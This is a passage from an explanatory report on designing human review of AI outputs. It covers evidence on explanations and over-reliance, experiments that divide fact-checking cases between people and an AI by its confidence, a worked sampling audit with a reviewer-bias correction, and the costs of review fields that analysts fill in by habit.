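The harm outweighs the benefit in this sum, but the evidence of harm is weaker than it looks. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations. They measured transparency, trust and responsibility in a survey after the twelve tasks, so people who had followed the AI may have reported more trust in it to justify what they had done. The simple correlation between seeing explanations and making negative consultations was only 0.105, which could easily be chance in a group of 200. The experiment gives a plausible account of how explanations could do harm but does not establish that these did.

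*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with a total of 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when they made checking the answer easier than solving the task from scratch. A link to the right row of the emissions table would meet this condition because the analyst can compare the two numbers in seconds. A buyer who sees a list of how much a car's mileage and age affected its predicted price still can't tell whether the prediction is right, so that explanation doesn't meet the condition.

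An explanation of a pass mark could be accurate and still mislead. If the fund's program displayed four reasons why 533 passed, with a tick beside each, the figure might look more thoroughly vetted. The list of what the program did not examine takes up the same space and is more likely to prompt a useful question.

### Sending each case to a person or a machine

In all these practices, a person and a machine work on the same case. Another option is to give each case to only one of them. Agarwal and colleagues tested this in the second round of their fact-checking experiment, using statements that GPT-4o had rated for the probability of being true. Under one rule, the AI decided alone when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and people decided the rest with the estimate on the screen. A second rule used slightly different cutoffs and hid the estimate from people.

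| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who saw the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who saw its probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI worked better than any arrangement in which one of them decided every statement. Once the AI had decided the statements it was confident about, showing people its estimates for the rest made little difference. An estimate near 50% contains little information, so people had little to over-rely or under-rely on.

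Agarwal and colleagues also calculated what an ideal program could achieve by combining each person's stated probability with the AI's. It would have reached 75.3%, hardly better than the best division of cases. The people had already seen the AI's estimate when they stated their own, so this is not quite a test of having them judge first. Still, it suggests that collecting a human opinion on every case isn't always worth the effort.

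The advantage of dividing cases between people and AI may shrink as AI improves. Using estimates from GPT-5.6 Sol, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best rule would still send some statements to people, but would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving every statement to the AI.

This method works only if the machine can detect when it is likely to be wrong about the question that matters. A proof checker reports no uncertainty about the proofs it accepts, so a rule based on its confidence would never send those theorems to a mathematician. For results that pass the check, it makes more sense to divide the questions between the machine and the reviewer than to divide the cases. The fund's program can confirm every unit and year, and the analyst can use the time saved to judge which figures matter.

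### A sampling audit

Even then, the analyst may have time to judge only some of the results. A sampling audit estimates how many of the rest matter. Suppose 400 figures passed the fund's check in one quarter. Someone draws 50 at random and gives them to a reviewer, who judges whether each figure could change one of the fund's decisions. The reviewer doesn't see the ticks, any AI importance scores or other people's judgments.

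If the reviewer finds that 12 of the 50 matter, the estimate for the whole batch is 24%, or 96 of the 400 figures. By Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, the 95% interval runs from about 14% to 37%, so between 57 and 150 of the figures probably matter. The true interval is slightly narrower because the sample is an eighth of the whole batch. To halve the width of the interval, the fund would need to judge about four times as many figures.

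The estimate also depends on the reviewer, who may call too many figures important or too few. The fund can measure this by mixing in old figures whose worth it already knows, much as METR mixed human-written changes into its code reviews. Suppose it adds ten figures that did change a decision and ten that turned out to make no difference. The reviewer marks eight of the first ten as important and one of the second ten. If p is the true share of important figures in the batch, the share that the reviewer marks should be

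0.80 · p + 0.10 · (1 − p)

Setting this equal to 0.24 gives p = (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.20. The corrected estimate is that 80 of the 400 figures matter, instead of 96.

Twenty known items are too few to make this correction precise. If the reviewer had marked two of the unimportant figures instead of one, the corrected share would have fallen from 20% to about 7%. But twenty are enough to expose a reviewer who marks everything or nothing as important. The known items have to look like the others, or the reviewer will recognise them. Grading people against hindsight is also a little unfair, since a figure may have changed a decision for reasons no one could have foreseen, so the fund should choose old figures whose importance depended on facts available at the time.

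An audit describes the batch as a whole and leaves the other 350 figures marked "not yet judged". It is also a poor way to find rare but important results. If only four of the 400 figures matter, there is a 58% chance that a random sample of 50 will contain none of them. An organisation worried about missing such results has to search for them, for example by asking which figures could change its upcoming decisions.

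The statistics are standard, but the audit is an invented example. Its weakest part is probably the human judgment, given how often the safety researchers who scored proposals for *TASTE* disagreed. Having a second reviewer judge the same 50 figures would show how much of the 24% depends on one person's opinion.

### Time, annoyance and habit

The time required is easiest to estimate for the audit. At ten minutes per figure, judging the 50 sampled figures and the 20 known ones takes just under 12 hours, whereas judging all 400 would take about 67.

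Judging first seems to add little time per case. The veterinary radiologists spent about three minutes per image in either order. The physicians in Everett's study took an average of 688 seconds per case when they answered first and 631 when the AI answered first. This difference could be due to chance, but it grew to a minute and a half when the researchers excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions. An extra minute is trivial for a difficult diagnosis, but it would add more than six hours to a batch of 400 figures that an analyst now approves at a glance.

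People also tend to dislike the designs that protect them. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment rated the forcing designs more complex than plain explanations. Across all the designs, participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. Ghosh and colleagues found that users thought the "what if" exercise more helpful, although the question about assumptions worked better. A company that chooses its review software based on staff preferences could therefore easily pick the less effective one.

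The most serious risk is that people will fill in the importance field by habit. If the form requires an entry before the analyst can move on, and a manager counts approvals per hour, analysts will soon enter "medium importance" on every line. The record would then be worse than one produced by a single "approve" button, because it would falsely appear to show that someone had judged each figure. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that any mandatory reflection can become routine, as checklists and written justifications already do. They hope unpredictable follow-up questions will make it harder to answer by habit. This is plausible, but the questions would also add to the annoyance.

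Some signs of habit, such as identical wording on hundreds of entries or judgments made seconds apart, are visible in the record. The fund can also detect habit by slipping a few known items into the ordinary queue. Signing each entry might help too, if the analyst has to explain how they reached the judgment.

Asking for fewer judgments probably helps most. The fund could require an entry only when someone wants to use a figure in a decision or a report, and have that person name the decision it might change. Most of the 400 figures would stay "not yet judged", and the analyst would have time to think about the others.
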